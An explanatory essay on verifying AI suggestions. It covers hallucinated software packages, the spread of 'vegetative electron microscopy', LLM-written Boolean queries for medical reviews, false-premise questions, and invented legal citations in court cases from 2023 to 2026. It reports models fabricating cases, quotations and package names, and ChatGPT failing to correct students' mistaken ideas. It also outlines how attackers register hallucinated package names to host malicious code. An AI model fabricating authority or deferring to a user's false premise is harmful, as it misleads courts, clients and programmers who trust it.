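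According to Wei's "verifier's law," AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. He lists properties that make a task suitable for training, such as a check that takes seconds and general agreement on what counts as a good solution. Furnas and colleagues found that people often disagree about what to call things. A newcomer doesn't need them to agree, because a term that brings up the right documents is good enough, even if some specialists prefer another.

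Preparation can make checking easier. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for code. Similarly, the homeowner could compare each suggested name with a picture in an illustrated guide to masonry stains.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus objects that fast generation can overwhelm whoever does the checking. AI can write a scientific paper in minutes, but each one takes hours to review. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he recommends automated checks for automated papers. A homeowner can manage eight names, but two hundred would be too many to check. Reviewers are also worse off than the homeowner because they spend their time on someone else's errors. Authors save time by submitting papers unchecked, so they have less reason to check them.

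### What a check is worth

Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $d$ the probability that it catches an error, and $L$ the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without a check, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. With one, it is $c + (1-p)(1-d)L$. The check therefore pays when

$$c < (1-p)\,d\,L .$$

The homeowner might ask a chatbot what the white fuzz is called and, on another day, what dose of a medicine to give a child. In the invented numbers below, the homeowner's time is worth $30 an hour and the chatbot is much more reliable about the medicine.

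| | Search term | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the suggestion is right ($p$) | 80% | 99% |
| Cost of a check ($c$) | $0.50 (one minute) | $5 (ten minutes) |
| Chance that the check catches an error ($d$) | 90% | 95% |
| Loss from an uncaught error ($L$) | $15 (half an hour of useless reading) | $50,000 (serious harm) |
| Expected loss without a check | $3 | $500 |
| Expected saving from the check, before its cost | $2.70 | $475 |
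| Expected total cost with the check | $0.80 | $30 |

Both checks are worth doing, but skipping the search-term check costs only $2.20 on average, while skipping the dose check costs $470, even though the chatbot makes twenty times as many errors with search terms as with doses. Under these assumptions, it would be reasonable to stop checking search terms once the chatbot is right more than about 96 percent of the time, and to stop checking doses once it is wrong less than once in 9,500 answers.

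A search term takes even less effort to check than the table implies, because the homeowner was going to run the search anyway. With a dose, the next step is to give the medicine, so checking it first is extra work.

The formula makes two simplifications that can matter. It treats a small chance of terrible harm as equivalent to its average cost in money, which few parents would accept. It also assumes that a check never rejects a correct suggestion. If a check rejects a correct suggestion with probability $f$, and losing that suggestion costs $V$, the cost of the check rises by $p f V$. With a search term, this happens when someone discards the right word because the first photographs happened to look different.

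The value of $d$ depends on what the check compares the suggestion with. Asking the same model again, for example, can't catch an error that it repeats every time. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) repeated questions that had led models to invent names of software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download. Of the invented names, 43 percent came up again in all ten attempts and 39 percent in none. For the names that always come back, repeating the question is a check with $d = 0$, and the agreement may even make the user more confident.

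### Does it exist, does it fit, and is there a better one?

The homeowner can check three things about a suggested term. The easiest is whether the term exists outside the chatbot's reply, which takes one search. As with Gemini's film titles, the search exposes most invented names but not real ones that are wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct. The rest didn't exist or were real but didn't apply. A lawyer could catch the nonexistent provisions by looking up their numbers, but would have to read the real ones to see that they didn't apply.

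Even this simple check can raise false alarms. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study of package names with newer models. Earlier versions of the paper compared the names with lists from 2025 and counted some correct names as invented, either because the package was newer than the lists or because the code correctly used a module's name that differed from its package's name. After Churilov fixed these and other mistakes, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. A newcomer can make the same mistake by rejecting a correct term because their reference book is too old or uses another country's spelling.

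Checking whether a term fits the problem takes some reading. The homeowner might compare photographs and then put a few drops of water on the wall, since salts dissolve and mold doesn't. This test gives better evidence than anything the chatbot writes.

Fok and Weld explain why some fit checks work and others fail. They considered experiments in which an AI recommended a decision and explained its recommendation, and a person made the final decision. They argue that an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the claim by following the path. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, the reader still has to judge the whole review.

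Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three others the pair also did better, but the recommendation and a confidence score helped as much without an explanation. In the remaining 21, the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations.

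The theory suggests that "How could I tell it apart from mold?" is a better follow-up question for the homeowner than "Why do you think it's efflorescence?" It may produce a test that the homeowner can carry out, whereas asking why invites a plausible account that is no easier to verify than the name. An explanation can also be useful without settling the matter. Fok and Weld argue that drawing 90 percent of the path through the maze would probably still save people enough work to help.

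They also point out that people can verify a solution only if they know enough about the task to recognize one. Anyone can compare two photographs of a wall, but the homeowner may not know what to look for in a sealer's data sheet. So a homeowner who can check the name may still be unable to check the advice that came with it.

Finding out whether a better term exists is much harder. Suppose one of Fok and Weld's mazes has three exits and the AI claims that one of them is the nearest. Following the AI's path shows that it leads out, but checking that it is the shortest also requires the shortest paths to the other two exits. Similarly, the homeowner can confirm that "efflorescence" is a real word that fits the wall without learning that salts crystallizing behind the surface are called "subflorescence". That may be the more useful term, since those salts are the ones that break the brick.

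No single lookup can show whether the model left out the right word, because a lookup only checks a word the model suggested. If the model suggests eight names for the white fuzz and none fits, the fuzz may still have a name.

### Invented names that come to exist

Searching for a term shows whether anyone has used it, which is usually good evidence that it means something. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is an exception. No such laboratory technique exists, though the phrase sounds like one. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated errors. Software digitizing papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique, because the Farsi words for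 "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models excerpts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. Some of these papers were older than the chatbots, so the models didn't create the phrase, but they can pass it on to new authors.

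A student who got this phrase from a chatbot and looked it up would have found it in journal papers that reviewers and editors had approved. Asking a publisher might not have helped either. When Retraction Watch (2025) asked Elsevier about a paper that claimed to have used the technique on cellulose made by bacteria, a spokesperson replied that the editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

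Reading the results would have been more useful than counting them. None of the papers could have explained how the technique works, because it doesn't exist. The phrase is also easier to recognize as a mistake now that the search results include news articles about it, but this helps only with errors that someone has already noticed.

People's names can spread in a similar way. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Maiberg (2026) reports on "ghost" researchers in the academic record with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A newcomer who looks up one of these names may find it in print and take that as evidence that the person exists.

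Public software registries let almost anyone publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker can put harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. Spracklen and colleagues therefore warn that a package isn't necessarily trustworthy just because it is in a registry. In their tests of 16 models, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open models did not exist.

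Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five invented the same 104 names. The models answered from memory, so a coding agent that looks up packages before recommending them might do better.

Such attacks seem to be rare. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. Churilov found evidence of harmful code in one of these packages, though most were not inspected. Part of the list had become public by accident, but those names were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted harmful code until the registries removed it.

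So an existence check would still have caught about 99 percent of these invented names after six months. But the few it misses may be the most dangerous, because an attacker has good reason to register a name that models produce repeatedly. A programmer who checks whether a package exists by installing it may also run its code. Looking up "efflorescence" carries no such risk, since the worst likely result is a page of irrelevant photographs. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a programmer needs to find out who published it and what it does, which takes longer than checking that it exists.

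## What checking the suggestions does not catch

A programmer can look up every package a model recommends, and the homeowner can look up every name it suggests for the white fuzz. But they won't learn from these checks what the model left out, or whether their question contained a mistake. Omissions matter most to people who need everything on a subject, so the best measurements of omissions come from medicine.

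### Missing terms in medical searches

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a narrow question, such as whether a vaccine works, and combines their results. Reviewers search databases such as PubMed with Boolean queries, which join alternative words for one concept with OR and different concepts with AND. A simple query is "(rabies OR lyssavirus) AND (vaccine OR immunization)". The database returns exactly the records that have at least one term from each pair of parentheses. According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), the query for a real review commonly has dozens of components.

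Small gaps add up when a query requires studies to match every concept. Suppose it has three concepts, and the words for each one match 90 percent of the relevant studies, independently of the others. The query then finds only $0.9^3 \approx 73$ percent of the relevant studies, even though every word in it is correct.

The missing studies can also change the conclusion. Suppose 12 trials use the term "heart attack" and find that a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent, while 8 trials of the same size use "myocardial infarction" and find no effect. The average reduction across all 20 trials is 12 percent, but a reviewer who searches only for "heart attack" will report 20 percent. PubMed adds this synonym automatically, but it can't do so for every pair of terms, and looking up "heart attack" would only confirm that it is a real condition.

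### Boolean queries from ChatGPT and later models

Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, gave ChatGPT the titles of published reviews and asked it for PubMed queries. On 72 reviews of diagnostic tests, the reviewers' own queries had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.02. A one-sentence request to ChatGPT produced queries with higher precision (0.05) but a recall of only 0.13. Adding a good query from another review to the prompt raised recall to 0.50. On a second collection of 40 reviews, the same prompt produced queries with a recall of 0.13, compared with 0.74 for the original queries.

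A user would have noticed the better precision but not the poor recall. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because assessors had judged relevance using the results of the original queries. A relevant study that only ChatGPT's query found might therefore have been left out of the count.

PubMed also labels its records with subject headings from a fixed list called MeSH. ChatGPT's queries contained about three headings each, and 55 percent of those headings were not on the list. These errors are easy to catch, but Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between a query's share of invented headings and how poorly it performed. Deleting the invented headings might therefore have recovered few of the missing studies. *A longitudinal study of subject headings created by generative AI models* (2026) still describes headings as an area where models often fall short.

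The results also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeatedly had ChatGPT build a query from the same study, which was already known to be relevant, precision and recall for some reviews ranged from 0 to 1.

*A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with newer GPT models and several open ones. With one version of GPT-3.5, recall on the diagnostic reviews was never above 0.15. The four researchers who ran the original experiment then repeated it with ten models. Their paper, *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025), attributes the low recall mainly to malformed queries, which returned nothing. When a program rejected such queries and had the model generate new ones, the same version of GPT-3.5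 reached a recall of 0.51.

The best model in this rerun, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.65 on the diagnostic reviews and 0.58 on the second collection. The reviewers' own queries reached 0.84 and 0.72. For a review about rabies vaccines, the queries from GPT-4 and some smaller models required every document to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". Both are real terms, but the reviewers needed the original studies, which are unlikely to use them.

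Asking a model to improve a good query can also make the query miss relevant studies. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's revisions of the reviewers' own queries raised precision from 0.02 to 0.08 but cut recall from 0.83 to 0.51.

### Training a model to find more

The same four researchers later trained a small model specifically for this task. In *AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a query, a program runs it on PubMed, and the model receives a reward that depends on the recall $r$ and the precision $p$:

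$$10\,r + 10\,r\,\log_{101}(1 + 100\,p).$$

Because the second term contains $r$, good precision adds few points when recall is low. A query with a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 0.3 gets about 1.7 points, while one with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.03 gets about 9.1.

The table gives the results for the 72 diagnostic reviews, using the prompt with the highest average recall for each model.

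| Author of the query | Average recall | Reviews with recall above 90% | Average number of documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.85 | 79% | 14,327 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 19% | 536 |
| o3 | 0.75 | 40% | 663 |
| AutoBool | 0.84 | 51% | 818 |

AutoBool almost matched the experts' average and, at half a minute per document, would have cut their reading from about 119 hours (14,327 documents) to about 7 (818 documents). But its queries missed at least a tenth of the relevant studies in about half of the reviews, while the experts' queries missed that many in a fifth of the reviews. A reviewer starting a new topic would not know whether AutoBool's query had missed that many.

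On the second collection, however, AutoBool passed 90 percent recall in more of the reviews than the experts did (35 percent against 25 percent). The experts' average recall was still slightly higher (0.72 against 0.68). On 1,000 recent reviews, AutoBool's average recall was 0.70 and o3's was 0.69, and each passed 90 percent in about a third of the reviews.

Dividing the work into steps may help without any training. Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, had GPT-4o-mini split a review's question into patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. The model then named the main concepts, listed synonyms and spellings for each, and joined them into a query. Across 81 reviews, the queries found an average of 87% of the relevant studies. They found all of them for 62 reviews and none for 3.

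These reviews were probably easier than most, because Nasser and colleagues left out those whose searches returned more than 1,000 records. They also took each review's objective from its published title and abstract, which nobody has at the start of a real review. They did not report precision, so it is unclear how much irrelevant material came with the studies. In one of the failures they examined, the word used was "workers" in an article and "adults" in the query.

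Outside medicine, *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) compares several ways of searching for the studies in 1,212 reviews. Boolean queries from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, found 10 percent of the studies. The experts' queries found 34 percent, though this understates the experts' work because converting their queries to search titles and abstracts removed many of the queries' features. A dense retriever given only the review's title and objective in ordinary language found 70 percent.

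The dense retriever could return up to 1,000 documents per review, and only 6 percent of the documents it returned were relevant, compared with 30 percent of those returned by the model's Boolean queries. The collection was also far smaller than PubMed. Still, a newcomer who can describe a subject but doesn't know its terms may find more by giving the description to a dense retriever than by having a model turn it into a Boolean query.

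### Questions that contain a mistake

The homeowner might ask, "Which mold killer works best on white fuzz on brick?" A chatbot could reply with the name of a real product that kills mold on brick. Looking up every statement in the reply would confirm it, but the product would not remove the fuzz, because the fuzz is made of salts, not mold.

In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of error among eight students who knew a little about machine learning. During a one-hour session that also included surveys and an interview, each student tried to fix a program that uses personal data to predict whether someone has a high income. The researchers had planted three problems in the program, and the students could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) as they liked.

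Requests such as "Give me the code for feature standardization" caused trouble. Standardization puts measurements such as age and working hours on a common scale. The program used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split data by whether a value is above or below a threshold. Rescaling the values leaves their order unchanged, so a random forest doesn't need it. ChatGPT supplied the code anyway. A student who looked up "feature standardization" would have found plenty of textbooks that recommend it for other kinds of model.

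Bo and colleagues report that ChatGPT did not firmly correct the students' faulty ideas, though it was not extremely sycophantic. Open questions such as "What is wrong with this code?" avoided introducing a wrong idea, but ChatGPT sometimes replied with more than ten possible fixes. The students struggled to pick the right ones and sometimes ignored good advice.

The unrepaired program scored 0.16 on new data, and the best possible score was about 0.32. The repaired programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse. Scores on a short quiz before the task had a correlation of 0.93 with these results, which suggests that the students needed some knowledge of the field to benefit from ChatGPT. This is only a hint, because the study had eight participants and no group working without ChatGPT. The model was also small, and newer models may object more often.

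A false assumption can be as simple as the belief that a phrase exists. In April 2025, people noticed that if they made up an idiom, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would explain it. In one of the best-known examples, reported in WIRED's *"You Can't Lick a Badger Twice"* (2025), the AI Overview explained that the phrase means you can't trick the same person twice. Google replied that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the little web content available.

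Searching for the exact phrase would have exposed this error, since nobody had used it before. The homeowner's assumption about mold is harder to expose, because mold does grow on basement walls and there are many pages about removing it. This is another reason to ask for several possible causes first.

### Searching for what one already believes

An assumption can also shape a series of questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research controversial public issues using either web search or a chatbot that ran searches for them. Chatbot users asked more questions that leaned toward their existing opinion. In a second experiment, a chatbot designed to share the user's opinion strengthened this tendency.

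This result is dated, since chatbots were much weaker then than they are now, and a newcomer's questions about salts in masonry are seldom political. But later research found a similar effect on less heated subjects. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with Google, ChatGPT and other tools. People who expected caffeine to be harmful tended to search for its risks, and those who expected it to be healthy tended to search for its benefits. Both groups got relevant answers that gave them little reason to change their minds.

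The problem therefore predates chatbots. Leung and Urminsky also found that people changed their beliefs more when a search engine or chatbot gave a broad answer to a narrow question. The makers of these tools could make broad answers the default, which would help users who don't realize their question is narrow.

### Learning from a summary

Even a correct and balanced answer may leave the reader with a shallow understanding. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (PNAS Nexus). In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else.

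Compared with people who had used web links, those who had read summaries felt they had learned less, put less effort into their advice, and wrote shorter and less original texts. Other participants, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic, were less inclined to follow this advice. The difference remained in an experiment where both groups saw the same facts, either as one summary or spread over several pages. It also remained when the summary came with web links. Melumad and Yun think people who use links learn more deeply because they have to find, compare and combine the information themselves.

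The experiments are large and well designed, but advice written a few minutes later is an indirect measure of knowledge. Participants may write a short text because they put less effort into writing, not because they understood less. They also had no particular need to learn about gardening. Someone who needs to fix a damp basement may read a summary and then go on to the building guides.

Bo and colleagues' study suggests something similar. All eight students said they had learned something from ChatGPT, but mostly details such as the names of a random forest's settings. Their confidence in repairing such programs did not rise.

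Other evidence shows that a language model can teach well when it is designed to. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) divided 194 Harvard physics students into two groups. One group studied the first topic with an AI tutor at home and the second in a class with group exercises, and the other group did the reverse. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time.

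This tutor gave the students one step at a time and had them attempt the problems themselves. The teachers had put the correct solutions into its instructions. The experiment covered only two lessons and compared the tutor with a class, not with web search. Together with Melumad and Yun's results, it suggests that how much people learn depends heavily on how much of the work they do themselves. A homeowner who asks a chatbot for questions to investigate will probably learn more than one who asks for a summary of efflorescence.

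### Asking for rival terms

The simplest remedy for omissions is to ask the model for other names for the same thing, the words that neighboring professions use, and the schools of thought that disagree. *A structured framework for effective and responsible generative artificial intelligence*, a guide for health researchers, recommends using chatbots to find how different disciplines describe a treatment, but it does not test this advice. Nasser and colleagues devoted one step of their chained prompts to synonyms, which gives the advice some support, but they did not test that step separately.

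A chatbot can also add too many words to a search. The librarian Aaron Tay examined library search tools that turn a question into a Boolean query in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*. For "heart attack", a model may add "chest pain", which has many other causes, so the search returns many irrelevant papers. Tay also passes on advice from systematic reviewers to leave out a concept if its wording varies too much. For example, a query for a drug and a disease, without words for the outcome, returns more papers to read but doesn't exclude those that describe the outcome in unexpected terms.

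Asking a search tool for another point of view may change little. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani, 2026) gave search models a scientific paper and instructed them to find others with a similar background, method or result. It scored how well the rankings followed the instruction from −100 to 100, where 0 means the instruction made no difference. Human experts scored 25, GPT-4o scored 1, and GritLM-7B, a model trained to follow search instructions, scored 2. A newcomer who wants papers from a rival school should therefore search for that school's own terms or authors.

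### Running several separate searches

Repeating a question in a new conversation removes the assumptions of the old one and can bring up terms that the first answer lacked. According to Tay, the library tools Primo Research Assistant and Web of Science Research Assistant produced a different query about one time in five when given the same question again, and Scopus AI did so almost half the time. This variation makes a search hard to reproduce, but a newcomer can benefit from it by combining the results.

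In their 2025 rerun, Wang and colleagues had models write a separate query from each of several known relevant studies, then joined the queries with OR. With GPT-3.5, recall on the 40 reviews rose to 0.74, about the same as the experts' 0.72. But only 0.02 percent of the documents found were relevant, compared with 3.4 percent for the experts. This approach is practical for someone who can sort the results by relevance and read the first fifty, but not for a reviewer who has to read every result.

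Comparing two searches can even give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant papers, another finds 15, and 10 papers are in both. The second search found half of the first one's papers. If the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the relevant papers, so there should be about 30. In general, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m},$$

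where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of relevant papers in each search and $m$ is the number in both. Here the two searches together found 25 papers, so about five are still missing.

Two conversations with language models are not independent, because models tend to miss the same papers. Their results therefore overlap too much, and the estimate of how many papers are missing is probably too low. A search by a librarian or a colleague makes a better comparison. Tay cites a study from Washington State University in which Primo Research Assistant and librarians each found relevant sources about 46 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of the tool's results also appeared in the librarians' searches, so each had missed many relevant sources that the other found.

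### Taking words from the documents

Documents can supply terms that neither the newcomer nor the model thought of. The homeowner who reads a few guides to efflorescence will eventually come across "subflorescence" and can then search for it. In the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT, starting from a well-chosen relevant study instead of only a title raised recall on the 40 reviews from 0.13 to 0.52. But the researchers picked the best study for each review after seeing the results, so a user should expect less.

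Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, tested the idea without a language model. For 12 medical reviews, two experienced librarians each built a search using only the most frequent words and headings in papers already known to be relevant. Another librarian built a search in the usual way. The searches based on word counts saved time but generally found fewer of the relevant studies. Results also varied between librarians using the same word counts. In one review, one found 84 percent of the relevant studies and the other found 39 percent, while the usual search found 58 percent.

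Frequent words in known papers are useful additional search terms, but they can't replace terms from other sources. If the known papers all come from one school of thought, searching with their vocabulary will lead to more papers from that school. Following citations can help, because an author may cite a paper that uses quite different words.

A newcomer can also test the search by setting aside a few relevant papers, preferably ones from a textbook or a colleague, and checking whether the search finds them. If it misses a paper that uses "workers" instead of "adults", the newcomer can find the missing word in the title or abstract and add it to the query.

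## When the answer is taken as fact

People who check a model's suggestions will catch many of its mistakes. But some people don't check before they copy a court case into a legal brief, add a reference to a report, or change what they eat. For them, it matters a lot how often the model is wrong.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A model asked a factual question from memory can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline to answer. The share of correct answers doesn't show how many of the other questions the model got wrong and how many it declined, which matters a great deal to someone who believes whatever the model writes.

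In 2025, OpenAI illustrated this with two small models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got about as many right (22 percent) but only 26 percent wrong, because it declined 52 percent. Even so, more than half of the answers it did give were wrong (26 out of 48). SimpleQA's questions were picked because an earlier model got them wrong, so everyday questions should produce far fewer errors.

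A more recent test, AA-Omniscience, comes from the research firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm launched it in November 2025, it defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right and has a hallucination rate $h$, it gets $(1-a)h$ of all the questions wrong. The share of wrong answers among those it actually gives is

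$$\frac{(1-a)\,h}{a+(1-a)\,h}.$$

At the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. It almost never declined to answer, so about 44 percent of its answers were wrong.

A year later, the rate for the best models is much lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports results from an updated version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released, had a rate of 4.2 percent, the lowest of any model that got at least 45 percent of the questions right. If the update kept the original definition, at most 5 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. If the 4.2 percent is instead a share of all the questions, up to 9 percent of the answers it gave could have been wrong.

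A model can achieve such a low rate without knowing more than its predecessors, by declining to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues hoped to encourage this by penalizing wrong answers. But people who use other models, or older ones, should expect more errors.

Even when the error rate is low, someone who needs many facts will likely get some wrong answers. A user who has checked a few answers and found them correct may stop checking before reaching a wrong one.

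### Cases that no court decided

Lawyers in England and the United States support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can be a good source of leads because a lawyer can look up and read each suggested case before relying on it.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed at the age of 11. The High Court in London heard a challenge to that decision in October 2026. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. Both sides agreed that no such case exists.

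The judges did not explain how the case got into the record, so it is unclear whether AI was involved. In a witness statement, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in the record did not come from *R v JTB* either, and were wrong in law. The judges found the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but decided that what mattered was whether the principles were correct. The boy's lawyer accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the rest. The challenge failed, so the nonexistent case did not change the outcome.

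*R v J* would have done almost no harm if the prosecutor had treated it as a lead. She could have typed the name into a database of court decisions, found nothing and searched for the principles instead. Because she put it in the record, the boy's lawyers had to look for a case that did not exist, then draft a new argument about it shortly before the hearing.

The same service had admitted in July that it had put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment. In November 2026, *MP High Court Pulls Up State For Citing Fake, AI-Generated Judgment* (Pahwa, 2026) reported a similar incident in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. The state government had cited the fake judgment, and the court said it expected the government's law office to verify such material.

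The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin, records that when the judge doubted the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

Searching for a case by name exposes most invented cases, but judges often name these cases in the decisions that condemn them. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the six, therefore brings up a real court document. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* covers how legal databases have had to choose a way to represent such cases. As with "vegetative electron microscopy", getting search results doesn't show that the case is real, so a lawyer has to read them.

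### A real case and an invented rule

A citation can also name a real case and describe it falsely. This happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

In January 2026, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal rules. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version, but the defendants found false statements in that one too. According to the judge's letter to the lawyers, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks around the invented sentences but kept the sentences themselves.

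For example, the corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the rule that fiduciaries "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". (A fiduciary, such as a company director, has a legal duty to act in another's interest.) *Perconti* is a real 2002 Delaware decision, but it concerns the use of a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such rule.

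Once the quotation marks were removed, the lawyer was no longer presenting the sentence as the court's exact words, but he was still presenting it as the law. He defended the corrected version by insisting that the authorities he cited "are real" and supported his arguments. Looking up *Perconti* would have confirmed only that the case was real. He had to read the decision to see that it did not contain the rule.

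*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on this and similar cases, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He gave the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI training. In November 2026, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of these precautions. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* also lists the sanction.

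His clients had won the dispute over fees in February. In both Delaware and London, the side that cited false authority still won because the judges worked out the law for themselves. A court with less time, or an opponent with no lawyer, might not have noticed the errors.

Others have made matters worse when they tried to correct their citations. A federal prosecutor in the United States filed a document with invented quotations and false descriptions of cases. Brinsa reports that he then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's office for professional misconduct found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. According to Masnick, of the website Techdirt, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake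 cases with one that cited more of them. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer who wrongly believed that her tool had already checked her citations.

New rules have begun to cover both kinds of error. The UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A bill that a New York senator introduced in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use invented authority in a ruling. According to Brinsa, the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions.

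Citing a case can be a mistake even when the case is real and accurately described. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. For example, a tenant who wants to stay in a flat might ask a chatbot for help and get an accurate account of a case about compensation for tenants who leave. An argument based on that case could suggest to the court that the tenant is willing to go.

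Some rough numbers suggest how low the error rate has to be before a lawyer can reasonably skip the check. Suppose it takes ten minutes to open a case and read the relevant part, the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, and reading the case catches 95 percent of errors. If an uncaught error costs the $2,500 that the Delaware lawyer paid, the check is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above

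$$\frac{50}{0.95 \times 2{,}500} \approx 2.1\%.$$

This assumes that somebody notices every error, which makes the check look more valuable than it is. But it leaves out the harm to the lawyer's reputation and the client's interests, and the time that others waste on the false citation. Some courts have imposed much larger penalties. Voss mentions one of more than $110,000 for a set of filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

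### How many such cases there are

Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Hicks, most of the people involved were representing themselves, and many cannot get a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that the people who filed such documents had mostly used chatbots.

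The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number of new cases has fallen during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first eight weeks of the fourth quarter added only 117, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also considers the total fairly small.

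The decline may be partly due to the delay before decisions reach the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. If the figures are by decision date and the cases were spread evenly over the second quarter, courts had decided about 1,600 of these cases by the middle of May, but the database listed only 1,455 on 17 May. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, though this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

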